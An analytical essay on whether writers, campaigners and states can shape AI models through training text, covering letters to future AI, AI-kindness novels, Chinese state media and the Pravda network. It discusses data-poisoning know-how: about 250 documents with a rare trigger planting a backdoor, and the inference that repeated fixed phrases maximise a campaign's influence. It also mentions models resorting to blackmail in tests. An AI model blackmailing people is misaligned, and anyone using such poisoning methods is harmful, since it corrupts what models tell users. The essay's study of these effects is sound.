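| Put labels such as "this answer is wrong" before the example | Otherwise the model has to predict the wrong answer before it learns that it was wrong | Follows from how models learn, but the size of the benefit is unknown |
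| Write at length | Models can now read whole books, and long text is scarce | His extrapolation: Olmo 3's filters drop documents that are too short, but also those that are too long |
| Record unusual experience, dead ends and plausible mistakes, not summaries | Models already know the common facts or can look them up | His extrapolation |
| Don't write fake documents from the future or similar tricks | Models can tell when and by whom a text was written | His judgment from prompts that failed |
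| Don't publish model-written text | Developers can generate better text themselves and will come to filter it out | He calls this "a bit speculative" and says the opposite seems true today |

The advice about labels is the easiest to follow. Suppose an author quotes a chatbot's claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy and explains two paragraphs later that the claim is false. A model in training processes text from left to right, so it learns to predict the false claim before it reaches the correction. Until then, the quotation itself is some evidence that the claim is true, since authors rarely quote a statement at length without a reason. If the author begins with "The following answer is wrong", the model learns to predict the claim as an example of an error. Gwern suggests that writers who don't want readers to see such labels can hide them as comments in a page's code. This might fail,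 because the software that turns web pages into plain text normally discards them.

Gwern also recommends a "barbell" of effort, in which a writer either dashes off something original without worrying about spelling or polishes a familiar idea until it is excellent. Work in between takes time and adds little. His ideal text is a farmer's account of building a fence, written in an African language that barely appears online. It covers the materials the farmer rejected, what broke and how the neighbours who had gossiped about him came to help. His example of the worst text is a chatbot's long, smooth and predictable political essay about the day's headlines.

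Gwern's ideal text would often fail to reach a model. An English-only filter would discard it, and a language detector might not recognise its language. Gwern also favours layered allusions, irony and jokes that a model can't explain, while quality classifiers like Olmo 3's score plain explanation higher. A model may well learn most from text that a filter rates badly. To satisfy both Gwern and the filters, a writer could describe an unusual experience in ordinary prose. The nurse, for example, would describe one family that asked her to keep quiet rather than repeat the general argument for honesty, which thousands have already made. She would say at the start whether she now thinks she did the right thing.

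### Letters to future AI

Some people address the models directly. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023), in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, asked a future AI to spare humanity and invited readers to share copies so that the letter would enter training data. They assumed the AI would neither love nor hate people, so they appealed to its interests. They argued that people might be useful later, and that other AIs might distrust a system that had killed its makers and taken their property. An apparent chance to exterminate humanity might also be a trap, or a simulation that people had built to test the AI.

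One reader objected by playing an AI with a trivial goal, which would keep people alive only until it had worked out that they were no use to it. Another quoted a warning from Microsoft's Bing chatbot that an AI might read some of the letter's reasons as threats or blackmail. A third asked why the letter pleaded with a machine that didn't exist yet instead of with the people trying to build it. In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter to make it less centred on human interests and admitted that the effort was probably quixotic.

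A letter like this could work by persuading a finished superintelligence, which would presumably know the arguments already, or by shaping a model during training. The second seems likelier, but appeals to self-interest may be the wrong thing to train a model on. When Hu and colleagues trained models on documents that recommended good behaviour as the best way to earn reward, the models cheated less but reasoned about reward more. Similarly, a letter that asks an AI to spare people because it might be punished could help teach a model that AIs behave well only out of fear, though nobody has tested this on letters.

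Byrne (2025) wrote that he had designed his post *An open letter to future AI* to be picked up by training runs. To that end, he opened it with lines that imitate a configuration file, full of Greek letters and invented variables. This is close to the gimmicks Gwern warns against, and simple filters remove text that consists largely of symbols.

The letters collected in 2026 are gentler. The blogger George Kao wanted to thank the AI systems he works with, but he had turned off the setting that allows companies to train on his chats. So he published a letter at /dear-ai on his website, asked others to do the same, and kept a list of their letters. His letter thanks the systems, admits that he doesn't know whether AI feels anything, and lists five qualities he hopes AI will develop, including telling the truth when it is hard and caring for those who can't return it. He asks people to use their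 own words, because developers filter out identical copies, and to check that their sites don't block crawlers.

Kao bases his hope partly on the documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues tested. Most of those described an AI reasoning through a particular hard choice, which seems to be why they worked. A letter that lists virtues contains much less of that reasoning.

Hankins (2026) reports in *Inheritance Protocol* that Olga Vox, a technologist and entrepreneur, began the project of the same name for a different reason. Vox objects that most of humanity takes part in creating AI "only as training material" while a few institutions build the systems. She distinguishes data, which a company can capture, from inheritance, which someone chooses to entrust. The project collects letters online and at the Burning Man festival, addressed to whoever will look back on us as ancestors.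 One anonymous letter from Kyoto, on sitting with a dying person, advises visitors not to fill the silence or correct the facts. The project may one day keep the letters in its own AI-powered library, so they could matter even if no developer ever trains a model on them.

### Novels and competitions

In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook, who runs an AI publishing project, proposed changing the balance of fiction about AI. He estimated that a training set of about a trillion words holds roughly a billion words of such fiction, with AI misbehaving in 700 million and behaving well in 300 million. Generating a 100,000-word novel with a model costs a few dollars, so 3,000 novels would double the good portrayals for about $7,000. All of these figures are his guesses, and he wrote that any plan for safe AI that depends on the internet being nice "is already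 doomed".

Alexander had made the same suggestion as a joke, at the end of a sceptical post written with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He later gave Silverbook $5,000 for about five thousand novels, according to an extract from his grant announcement reprinted in *Here's an Idea for You* (benedante, 2025). In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook explains that models wrote poor plots and ran on too long, so he gave them outlines of existing stories and told them to add a helpful AI companion. About 2,000 outlines came from models' summaries of popular public-domain fiction, and the rest from a collection of plot summaries, each with three random storytelling conventions mixed in.

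His next project was a set of stories about a benevolent being named only by a symbol, so that models would have no earlier associations with it. A reader pointed out that a group on Reddit already used the symbol heavily, so Geodesic Research, which was going to test the stories, decided to use a completely new token. Silverbook wrote that he didn't really expect the idea to work. Tice and colleagues tested both sets of stories and found that they had much less effect than documents about AI facing hard choices.

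Animal advocates have copied the approach. *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, an announcement by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) and Sentient Futures, invites people to type a prompt into a website that generates an essay or story about AI protecting animals or digital minds. Software scores each piece for compassion, and the highest scorers share $5,000 in prizes. The organisers plan to collect the best pieces into packets for midtraining and offer them openly to AI laboratories, so the text would get special weight only if a developer agreed. The two groups' *Selected Stories* offers the six winning entries of a related competition for the same purpose.

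Some campaigners overstate the evidence. *Hyperstition for Animals*, a contest that closed in April 2026, paid $100 each for ten essays. Its organizers told entrants that pro-animal text on the internet makes AI more likely to treat animals morally, and added, "This isn't speculation." The experiments behind such claims used thousands of purpose-made documents, not ten essays on the open web.

### Is there any point beyond human readers?

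Goedecke wants models to pass his ideas on to people, and he thinks anything more ambitious is pointless. He argues that shaping the personality of future AI may be impossible, because no one can outweigh thousands of years of text or sway a system much cleverer than any human. If it is possible, he expects AI companies to take over the process and instil whatever beliefs suit them. He therefore advises people to write more and publish without a paywall, but not to change their style.

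The second half of Goedecke's argument, that developers will decide what models believe, is probably too strong. Companies do control the process, but they give instructions only on matters they have thought about, and on other matters the model relies on its training text. The campaigners who offer packets to laboratories also avoid his objection by writing for the developers. His argument is stronger against a lone essayist, who has no access to developers.

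His warning about style also has some support. The American Scholar reports that public relations firms now advise clients to use many headings and a clear structure so that chatbots will notice their text. A critic on the literary blog The Common Reader welcomes the idea of AI readers and compares it with Horace's hope that his poems would outlast bronze. A reader complains in reply that AI feedback pushes every essay towards bullet points and business prose. The critic later read some entries in a 2026 contest for AI-written fiction. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* (2026) judges them competent but not especially good, and notes that ChatGPT rated the work very highly. Authors who write to please current models might therefore produce prose that few people want to read.

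### Imposing one's tastes on descendants

Alexander's deepest doubt is whether anyone should want this influence. He separates the ground rules of a good society, such as freedom, fairness, education and mutually beneficial trade, from the personal tastes that people build on top of them. A liberal society shares the ground rules and leaves the tastes to each person. If a future AI models human beings and takes their values into account, as an author might hope, it must already have the ground rules, so the author has nothing to add to them. That leaves only personal taste, which by definition no one should impose on others.

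He tests this by asking whether he may vote against abolishing love if everyone in the year 3000 wants to, and whether he may stop his descendants from writing bad poetry if a far greater intelligence can find no objective basis for his preferences. He doesn't want his "dead hand" reaching into their lives, though he isn't sure a good liberal should have no opinions about love. He also imagines an AI that asks everyone who has ever lived about open moral questions, but thinks a short list of opinions would then do as well as a career of writing. When an acquaintance with connections at major AI companies asked him to recommend books for training AI in humanity's wisdom, he couldn't name one.

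One reply is that his argument starts from an AI that already has the ground rules, while developers are still trying to give them to today's models, some of which resorted to blackmail in tests. Writing in favour of honesty or against coercion could help with that. Gwern would answer that staying silent doesn't free descendants from other people's tastes, because the model learns from whoever did write.

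It can also be hard to tell a basic moral rule from a preference. The nurse thinks it a basic duty to tell dying patients the truth, but in some countries families expect the doctor to tell them first and let them decide how much the patient hears. She might avoid imposing her values on the future by giving her reasons and describing the cases that trouble her, so that later readers and AIs can disagree with her more easily. That is harder if her story presents her practice as the only decent one.

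Alexander's unease at being imitated is more personal. He has no practical objection to a model that can write like him, but says it gives him the creeps. Current imitations exaggerate the habits he likes least in his own prose. He would not want even a perfect copy, because he thinks a superior intelligence should keep whatever was good in his style and drop the rest. He does not want to be an exhibit of what bloggers were like "when everyone was stupid". Cowen looks forward to being imitated, as a way to keep an audience. The disagreement is about taste, so neither man can settle it for other authors. Those who share Alexander's feeling can still publish arguments and leave out the personal detail that Cowen recommends.

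### Is it propaganda?

The charge of propaganda is easiest to understand through the Pravda network, which deserves it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes the network as a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material and place it where crawlers will collect it for training. The article warns that models will repeat the material indefinitely unless developers exclude it. Someone who publishes five thousand novels to make AI kinder uses much the same method for a purpose more people would approve of.

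The usual reply is that every writer whose work ends up in training data already helps shape models. In *Public Blog Posts Are Training Data*, kody-w (2026) makes this reply and says he differs only in knowing it. He adds that his posts are honest accounts of real work and that he doesn't inflate them or pretend to be several people. The first point shows only that influence isn't wrong in itself. Con artists and good teachers both influence people, so the fact that influence is common doesn't justify any particular case of it. His second point matters more, because the Pravda network is honest neither about the facts nor about who is speaking.

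By that standard, Kao's letters and the packets for laboratories do well, since they have named authors and a stated purpose. Silverbook's novels are harder to judge. He announced what he was doing and released them as a labelled dataset, so nobody who finds them there will take them for human work. If other people spread the same text over thousands of anonymous pages, as his title proposes, a reader or a filter could no longer tell that it came from a single project. A large volume of text can mislead even when every sentence is honest, because a model learns how common something is partly from how often it appears in the training data.

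### Who may shape the corpus?

Developers have by far the most influence, and there is a good argument that they should, because they are responsible for the finished system and someone has to choose the training mix. Anthropic has published its constitution for Claude and how it trains models on it, so outsiders can at least criticise them. The petition *Demand Transparency in AI Training Data* calls such shaping covert and says that most of the industry discloses nothing, though it grants that Anthropic is the most open. The petition is advocacy, so it is weak evidence of what companies do, but it identifies the real problem, which is that the public can't object to choices it never hears about.

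States can claim to speak for more people than a company can, but a government that hides its role loses that claim, and one that publishes openly still has far more resources than its critics. Campaigners for animals have an unusual justification, since animals can't write and are represented in a corpus only if people write on their behalf. But how much weight to give a hen's interests is among the questions people disagree about most, so Alexander's distinction applies to these campaigners too. In *Machining Friction*, rhorst, an educator and AI researcher who finds the idea of stories as training data "both horrifying, and very (very) neat", argues for protecting a diverse range of imagined futures. On that view, preventing any one group from supplying most of the text matters more than who contributes.

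Many authors don't want to take part. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2024) note in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* that many writers have expressed outrage at companies using their work without consent or payment. Gwern grants that someone may have a moral objection, and that models can identify anonymous authors by the style of what they publish, but he still thinks staying out is a mistake. kody-w argues that opting out mostly doesn't work. This is partly true, since companies may ignore a site's wishes, but Common Crawl and the developers of the Apertus model respect them.

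An author who withdraws their work from a training corpus gives up almost no influence on the model, because one author's share of the corpus is so small. The loss is larger when the people who withdraw share an opinion. Suppose that 1,000 authors write about AI and art, and 600 of them think companies should ask permission while 400 don't (the numbers are invented). If half of the first group blocks crawlers and nobody in the second group does, the corpus holds 300 authors for permission and 400 against, so the majority opinion among authors becomes the minority opinion in the model's training data.

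If writers refuse to let AI companies use their work, their ideas may still reach models through people who quote and argue with them. Refusal can also influence developers directly, since companies have paid to license text that they couldn't freely take. A nurse who wants to be heard and doesn't want payment has little reason to block a crawler. A novelist seeking a contract may reasonably accept slightly less influence on a future model's opinions.

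## Can one writer or an organised group move a model?

A nurse who lets crawlers collect an essay from her site adds only about 2,700 tokens to their data. FineWeb, an open corpus of English web text, holds 15 trillion tokens, so her essay would be about one part in 5.6 billion of it.

Scott Alexander uses this kind of proportion to argue against writing for AI. On Astral Codex Ten, he imagines publishing a good case for atheism. If a future model took a weighted average of every religious opinion in its corpus, his essay would barely affect the result, because the corpus would include millennia of other writing. He expects a few savvy people to publish 5,000 novels on a subject, as Silverbook did for kind AI, and everyone else to "drown in irrelevance".

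The novels would also make up a tiny share of a large training set. At 100,000 tokens each, 5,000 novels come to 500 million tokens, or 0.003% of FineWeb. Yet Tice and colleagues changed their models a great deal with the same amount of synthetic text, because they put it into a midtraining mix of 50 billion tokens, where it made up 1%.

| 500 million tokens compared with | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
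| All of FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | 0.003% |
| The part of FineWeb about AI | 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.04% |
| A 50-billion-token midtraining mix | 50 billion tokens | 1% |
| Fiction in FineWeb that shows AI behaving well | 4.5 billion tokens | 11% |

The AI row assumes that a keyword filter would flag 9.3% of FineWeb, the same share it flagged in the corpus Tice and colleagues used. The fiction row is very rough because it scales up Silverbook's guess.

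The Tice experiment suggests that the smaller comparisons matter more, since its documents about aligned AI had more effect than about ten times as much everyday writing about AI. A passage about an AI facing a hard choice evidently has much more effect per token than a page that happens to mention neural networks.

A campaign could afford a larger dose but would struggle to get it into the training data. Reaching 1% of FineWeb would take 150 billion tokens, the length of 1.5 million novels. At the roughly $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues paid, that much machine-written text would cost about $75,000. The campaign would then have to put the text where crawlers would find it, get it past the filters, and escape developers' notice.

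### What the raw share leaves out

A model learns to predict what comes next in a given context, and most of its training text has little bearing on any particular context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forty pages describe how the night nurses of one island hospital answer a patient who asks whether he will live until morning, and that the retired nurse wrote four of them. Her pages supply a tenth of the direct evidence about how such a passage continues, and still would if the developer added another trillion tokens about football. If she argues instead that doctors in general should tell the truth, her share of the evidence is much smaller, because textbooks, court judgments and hospital dramas also cover that subject, and it shrinks as the corpus grows to include more of them.

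Writing on a subject that few others cover won't necessarily influence a model. The model also fills gaps from related text, such as what nurses elsewhere say, and four pages may have no lasting effect if the model trains on each page only once.

Cleaning and weighting also change a text's share of the training data. A duplicate filter reduces forty copies of one essay to about one, but it would let through 5,000 differently worded novels. Developers may repeat a page that scores well and drop one that scores badly. A text's share increases most when a developer decides to use it. Moving the novels from a crawl the size of FineWeb into the small midtraining mix raises their share three-hundredfold.

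A few hundred documents can plant a narrow behaviour in a model, but that doesn't show they could change a broad trait such as honesty. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 malicious documents could plant a narrow behaviour almost regardless of the model's size, up to the 13 billion parameters they tested. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, cites this result as a reason to fear propaganda in training data, but the result doesn't support that conclusion. Attackers usually tie such a behaviour to a rare trigger, such as an odd string of characters, that appears nowhere else in the corpus. Their documents are therefore the only evidence about what comes after the trigger, however much other text the developer adds. Post-training conversations don't contain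 the trigger either, so they don't change the behaviour. By contrast, thousands of writers have covered honesty from many angles, and nearly every post-training conversation gives the model more evidence about it.

### What the AI-written novels achieved

Silverbook's project, Hyperstition AI, is the best-documented attempt by a small group. *Hyperstition* is the idea that stories about AI help bring about the AI they describe. *Hyperstition progress report*, a post about the first 500 novels, describes the plan as "dilution of pollution is our solution" and admits that human readers would find the books poor. When Silverbook released all 5,000 novels, he wrote that people at some laboratories were already experimenting with the books to see whether they could quickly disprove the idea.

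The second report, *Special Persona Training*, covers forty thousand shorter stories of about ten thousand words each, or roughly half a billion tokens. They feature beings who are always helpful to humanity, in settings from Song Dynasty China to the Great Depression, and each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. The models had trouble with some principles, such as "No Racism", where the obvious antagonist was a very racist man, and "Minimize existential risk", where it was a Doctor Apocalypse character.

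The report describes the results as "mildly positive". Telling a model that it was one of these beings seemed to work, but the stories had less effect than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. The report's author is now more pessimistic that fiction is an efficient way to give an AI a character. He suspects the stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but still far less repetitive than training requires, and suggests trying something like CocoMelon, a cartoon series for toddlers. He also doubts that developers should tell a deployed model it is an angel, since that would confuse it about what it is.

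"Mildly positive" is generous, because filtering may explain part of the gain and the documents about AI facing hard choices did far better. Those documents, which Tice and colleagues generated, were also cheaper. Silverbook called his $5,000 grant "a useful drop in the bucket" towards about a billion tokens, so his text cost at least ten times as much per token.

Neither report offers evidence that the stories changed a model through the open web. The measured effect came from researchers who agreed to train on the stories in concentrated form. Still, a public dataset and a fairly clear negative result about gentle fiction are an achievement for a small grant.

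### State media in Chinese training text

Governments that control their press have put far more text into training corpora than any campaigner has, perhaps without trying to. Brandon Stewart, who worked on the main study of this, says in an article from his university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that state efforts to shape discourse can influence models "sometimes unintentionally".

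In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles. About 3.1 million matched, which is only 1.64% of the Chinese documents but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

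Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official domains would miss most of them. CulturaX had also been deduplicated, but the scripted wording remained because the pages containing it differed in other ways.

To test what such text does, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on little Chinese text. One version trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about the same subjects and dates, and another on random Chinese web pages. All three then had standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text shifted its answers in the same direction, but less. When asked in Chinese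 whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered no and described China's system as a people's democracy.

The articles were concentrated in the training text, and the model had little other Chinese text to offset them, so they probably have a smaller effect in a commercial corpus than the 80% figure suggests. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is better evidence, because both came from the same controlled press. The slant also outlasted post-training. This fits other experiments, in which later training mostly changed the stances it covered, and English conversations are unlikely to cover much Chinese politics.

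Commercial models show a matching pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time, and about 50% of the time when the question wasn't about China. When a language model judged the answers, the effect was stronger in larger models, at 88% for Claude Opus and 69% for Claude Sonnet. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, models' answers tended to be more favourable to a government in its own language where the press was less free.

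People who write in Chinese may be warmer about China than people who write in English, whether or not anyone scripts what they write. The comparison across countries makes this less likely to be the full explanation, though a competitive press also publishes more bad news. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive alone, but that state influence best explains the results of all six.

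Unlike a campaigner, a state can also reduce the amount of competing text. Censors remove critical pages, and state outlets often stay free to read while independent newspapers put up paywalls or block crawlers.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of one kind of content, phrases its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. Based on a smaller case covering the vaccine schedules of more than 59 countries, they suggest that public-health bodies can have this influence too. Their point about phrasing implies that a campaign would do best to repeat a few fixed phrases across pages that otherwise differ, which refines the usual advice to avoid copies.

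### Did chatbots learn from the Pravda network?

Researchers who track the Pravda network believe it was built to influence AI models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The American Sunlight Project, whose researchers wrote the article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had already named the tactic "LLM grooming".

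*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed article in Harvard's Misinformation Review, disputes this. In April 2025 the study put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, several times each. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, and only four of those used the link to back the falsehood. Almost all the links came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The article attributes the links to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. It also faults NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

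The two explanations can overlap, because a propagandist can deliberately publish on topics that few others cover. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, describes grooming in those terms. The narrowness of the questions also doesn't show whether the answers came from training or live search, since a model that had learned an obscure claim in training would also repeat it mainly when someone asked an obscure question. The clean test is to ask the same questions with live search switched off.

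DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site and found 37 articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The chatbots that NewsGuard and the Harvard article tested in early 2025 can have learned very little from 37 articles. Live search better explains their answers, unless the companies' own crawlers had collected much more.

Nobody yet knows whether newer models have learned the material. DFRLab's method is to give a base model the opening sentence of an article and see whether it continues word for word. The model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has no training data from after December 2023, so it predates most of the Pravda articles. Older propaganda gave mixed results:

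- An article from January 2023 by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost verbatim.
- A site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 archived pages, and DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them.
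- Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites, loads its articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive holds empty pages. Plain-text press releases on the same sites did get through, and the model could recite one about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq War.

Whether a model can recite a text is a poor test of whether the text influenced its opinions. A model might absorb a claim from 10,000 pages without being able to quote one, or quote an article without adopting its view because other training text contradicts it. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers on Russian foreign policy. But all 40,000 would make up 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion pages Common Crawl collects each month, before any filtering. The prediction is more plausible for narrow claims, and for languages with little text, where DFRLab expects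 the imbalance to be clearest. DFRLab's claim that only full retraining can remove such content also seems too strong. Erasing every trace may require that, but post-training can change a model's stance with much less work.

### What a score for a name measures

People can check whether AI models know who they are on In the Weights, a website by two former OpenAI employees. The site asks several models, without web search, who a person is and combines the answers into a strength score, according to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*. The highest score is 996, for names like Mozart and Taylor Swift. The site's makers warn that models can invent biographical details and that common names often do worse.

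*Who's in the weights?*, an unsigned experiment, tested the site's 13 models on 291 people. Scores rose loosely with how often people look someone up on Wikipedia, but they also depended heavily on the model. The most confident model averaged about 90 out of 100 across these people, and the least confident about 18. Some models identified one Georgian judoka with high confidence, while several could not identify him. The models agreed more on how people ranked, with a typical correlation of 0.65 between two models' rankings.

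Such a score can't establish whether a model was trained on a writer's work. The critic Anthony Moser, quoted in Powered by AI's *In the Weights is your new AI-centric vanity search*, calls the tool "literally the same as asking 13 chatbots to tell you about yourself". A journalist who got 735 wrote in The New Republic's *I Didn't Realize How Much AI Chatbots Were Stealing My Work* that the site shows how much of a writer's output AI companies have trained their chatbots on. Her articles may well be in the corpora, but a model could also learn her name and subjects from author biographies and other people's comments on her reporting. She also asked the chatbots which of her works their developers had used, and Gemini described her coverage of poverty. A chatbot has no list of its training documents to consult, so its answer is a plausible description of her career.

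Recall of a writer's name shows that a model connects it with some facts, but not that the writer's arguments changed any answer. A writer can also have influence without being recalled by name. If nurses took up the retired nurse's way of putting a hard truth and wrote about it in their own words, a model could recommend it to a grieving family without having learned anything about her. An unusual term is a better marker than a name, because its appearance in an answer that never mentions the author shows that the idea has spread. Tanya Reilly's "glue work" reached GPT-5 this way. Even then, the term shows only that the model has learned the idea, and only a comparison with a model trained without the idea could show a change in disposition.

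### Who can change what

The smallest contributor with a realistic chance depends on what they hope to change.

| Aim | Smallest realistic contributor | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| What a model says about a rarely discussed practice or term | One writer | Plain text on an open page, few rival accounts, other people who take it up |
| Practical guidance in a language that one country dominates | A ministry or similar institution | Many pages with steady key phrases |
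| Political stances in such a language | A state | Years of coordinated text and few critical pages |
| The general character of an AI assistant | A developer | Control of midtraining and post-training |

The first row rests mostly on reasoning from how models learn, and the second on one small study. There is no good evidence that any outside publisher, including the Russian state, has shifted a model on much-discussed political questions in English through its training text.

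A small contributor who cares about the last row has to go through a developer or a research group. The easiest way to do that may be to write something they will want to build on. Tice and colleagues tested models on a scenario about an AI designing its successor, which came from a few sentences in *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story for human readers. For each such scenario, they generated an average of about two million tokens about an AI that behaves well, as much text as 750 essays the length of the nurse's.

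## Will present writing still matter after a transition to far more capable AI?

The last two conditions for lasting influence apply after a model is finished. The retired nurse's influence has to carry over when a new model replaces the one trained on her essay, and it has to last if a far more capable AI examines its own views.

### How old text gets into new models

Crawled text can outlive the website it came from, because developers reuse archives and one another's datasets. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, four of which trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. That corpus combines an earlier model's corpus with two more web crawls and web text from Nemotron, a family of datasets that Nvidia publishes. Nemotron data make up about 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026), and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026)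 lists Nvidia's web text among the main sources of an 8.2-trillion-token corpus. If the nurse's essay passed Nvidia's filters once, it could reach all three model families without anyone looking at it again. If the filters removed it, it could reach them only through their other crawls.

Developers also train on human writing that a model has rewritten. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company DatologyAI picked high-quality web pages and had models turn them into question-and-answer pairs, make their tone more instructive, or condense them, which produced about 6.5 trillion tokens. The nurse's argument might survive this rewriting intact, but her hesitations and phrasing probably wouldn't.

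The K2-Horizon team built a pipeline that could use a single page as a source for many new texts. They collected about 6 million questions, which a language model had written as follow-ups to questions from Quora and Google searches. For each question, software retrieved the eight most relevant documents from an index of 994 million. Another model then wrote new texts that had to draw on those documents, in forms such as lesson plans, legal memoranda and critiques. The result was 1.1 billion texts, or about 180 per question. Suppose one question was whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, and the nurse's essay was among the eight documents. Her essay would then have been a source for about 180 new texts. But eight documents for each of 6 million questions is at most about 48 million documents, so the pipeline can have used fewer than 5% of the index.

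The model that writes the new texts adds its own leanings. In this pipeline, that model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI had released for anyone to use, so OpenAI's choices may influence about 3 trillion tokens of another developer's training text.

Subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of a trait to a model through another model's output, might also carry influence forward. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers. They then trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, which made it more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

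If this worked between generations, one corpus could influence a whole line of models and leave no visible trace in their training text. Nief and colleagues found the effect too fragile to make that likely. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters, as developers do in pretraining, instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the instructions that preceded each example. A student whose teacher loved wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those from training and in 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before training. Cloud and colleagues had also seen no transfer between different base models, and a new generation usually has a different base model from the one it replaces. The evidence from open models may not apply to commercial ones, because the effect was reliable in OpenAI's models and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning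 service works.

A document that the developer keeps and reuses is a much more dependable carrier. Anthropic can turn its constitution into training text again for each new Claude, and Kutasov and colleagues write that the company has applied these methods to every released model since Opus 4.5. To make conversations about ethical dilemmas, they divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write a scenario for each, draft a reply, and rewrite the reply to fit the section. Without that rewrite, the misalignment rate in their tests was 19% instead of about 1%. The people who wrote the constitution therefore influence every generation at close to full strength, and the nurse could have the same influence only by persuading them.

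### People who learn from models

Opinions can also pass from one generation of models to the next through human readers. A model learns from what people write, people adopt some of what they read in its output, and the next model learns from what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop makes a population's views less diverse and can entrench false beliefs.

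Their mathematical model is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose 100 nurses each try to estimate what share of dying patients want to hear the truth. They keep asking patients, and they also consult a chatbot that has learned from all of their reports. Each nurse treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although her own earlier opinion is part of it, so she counts that opinion twice. Her firmer opinion then goes back into the chatbot. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will almost surely never settle on the true value if

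(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

Here N is the number of participants including the chatbot, λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. Each round trip from the chatbot to the nurses and back multiplies the group's existing confidence by the left-hand side. With weights of 0.2 and 0.1, that factor is 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2. Existing confidence doubles on every trip while new conversations with patients add only a steady amount, so the group's early beliefs outweigh everything patients say later. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, and the group eventually gets the right answer.

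Early opinions have a great advantage in this model, which is a theoretical reason to publish soon. But the model assumes that people never learn to discount a chatbot that echoes them. Qiu and colleagues also note that people trust each voice less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and abilities an AI gains without human data work against this advantage.

The researchers also looked for the loop in a simulation. In it, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was those opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline would be good for young people, the group ended up near one extreme. The researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

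Qiu and colleagues studied real users through about 838,000 conversations on a website that offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, and checked whether variety started to fall faster when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. But over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the heaviest users, tracked individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. A new version may also change what people use a chatbot for, which could affect variety without any feedback loop. The study measured only users' ideas, so it can't show that a later model learned the narrower range.

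If the loop is real, it helps opinions that are already common. The nurse's belief in honesty would persist if most people who talk to chatbots share it, but in that case it would have persisted without her essay.

### What crowds human writing out

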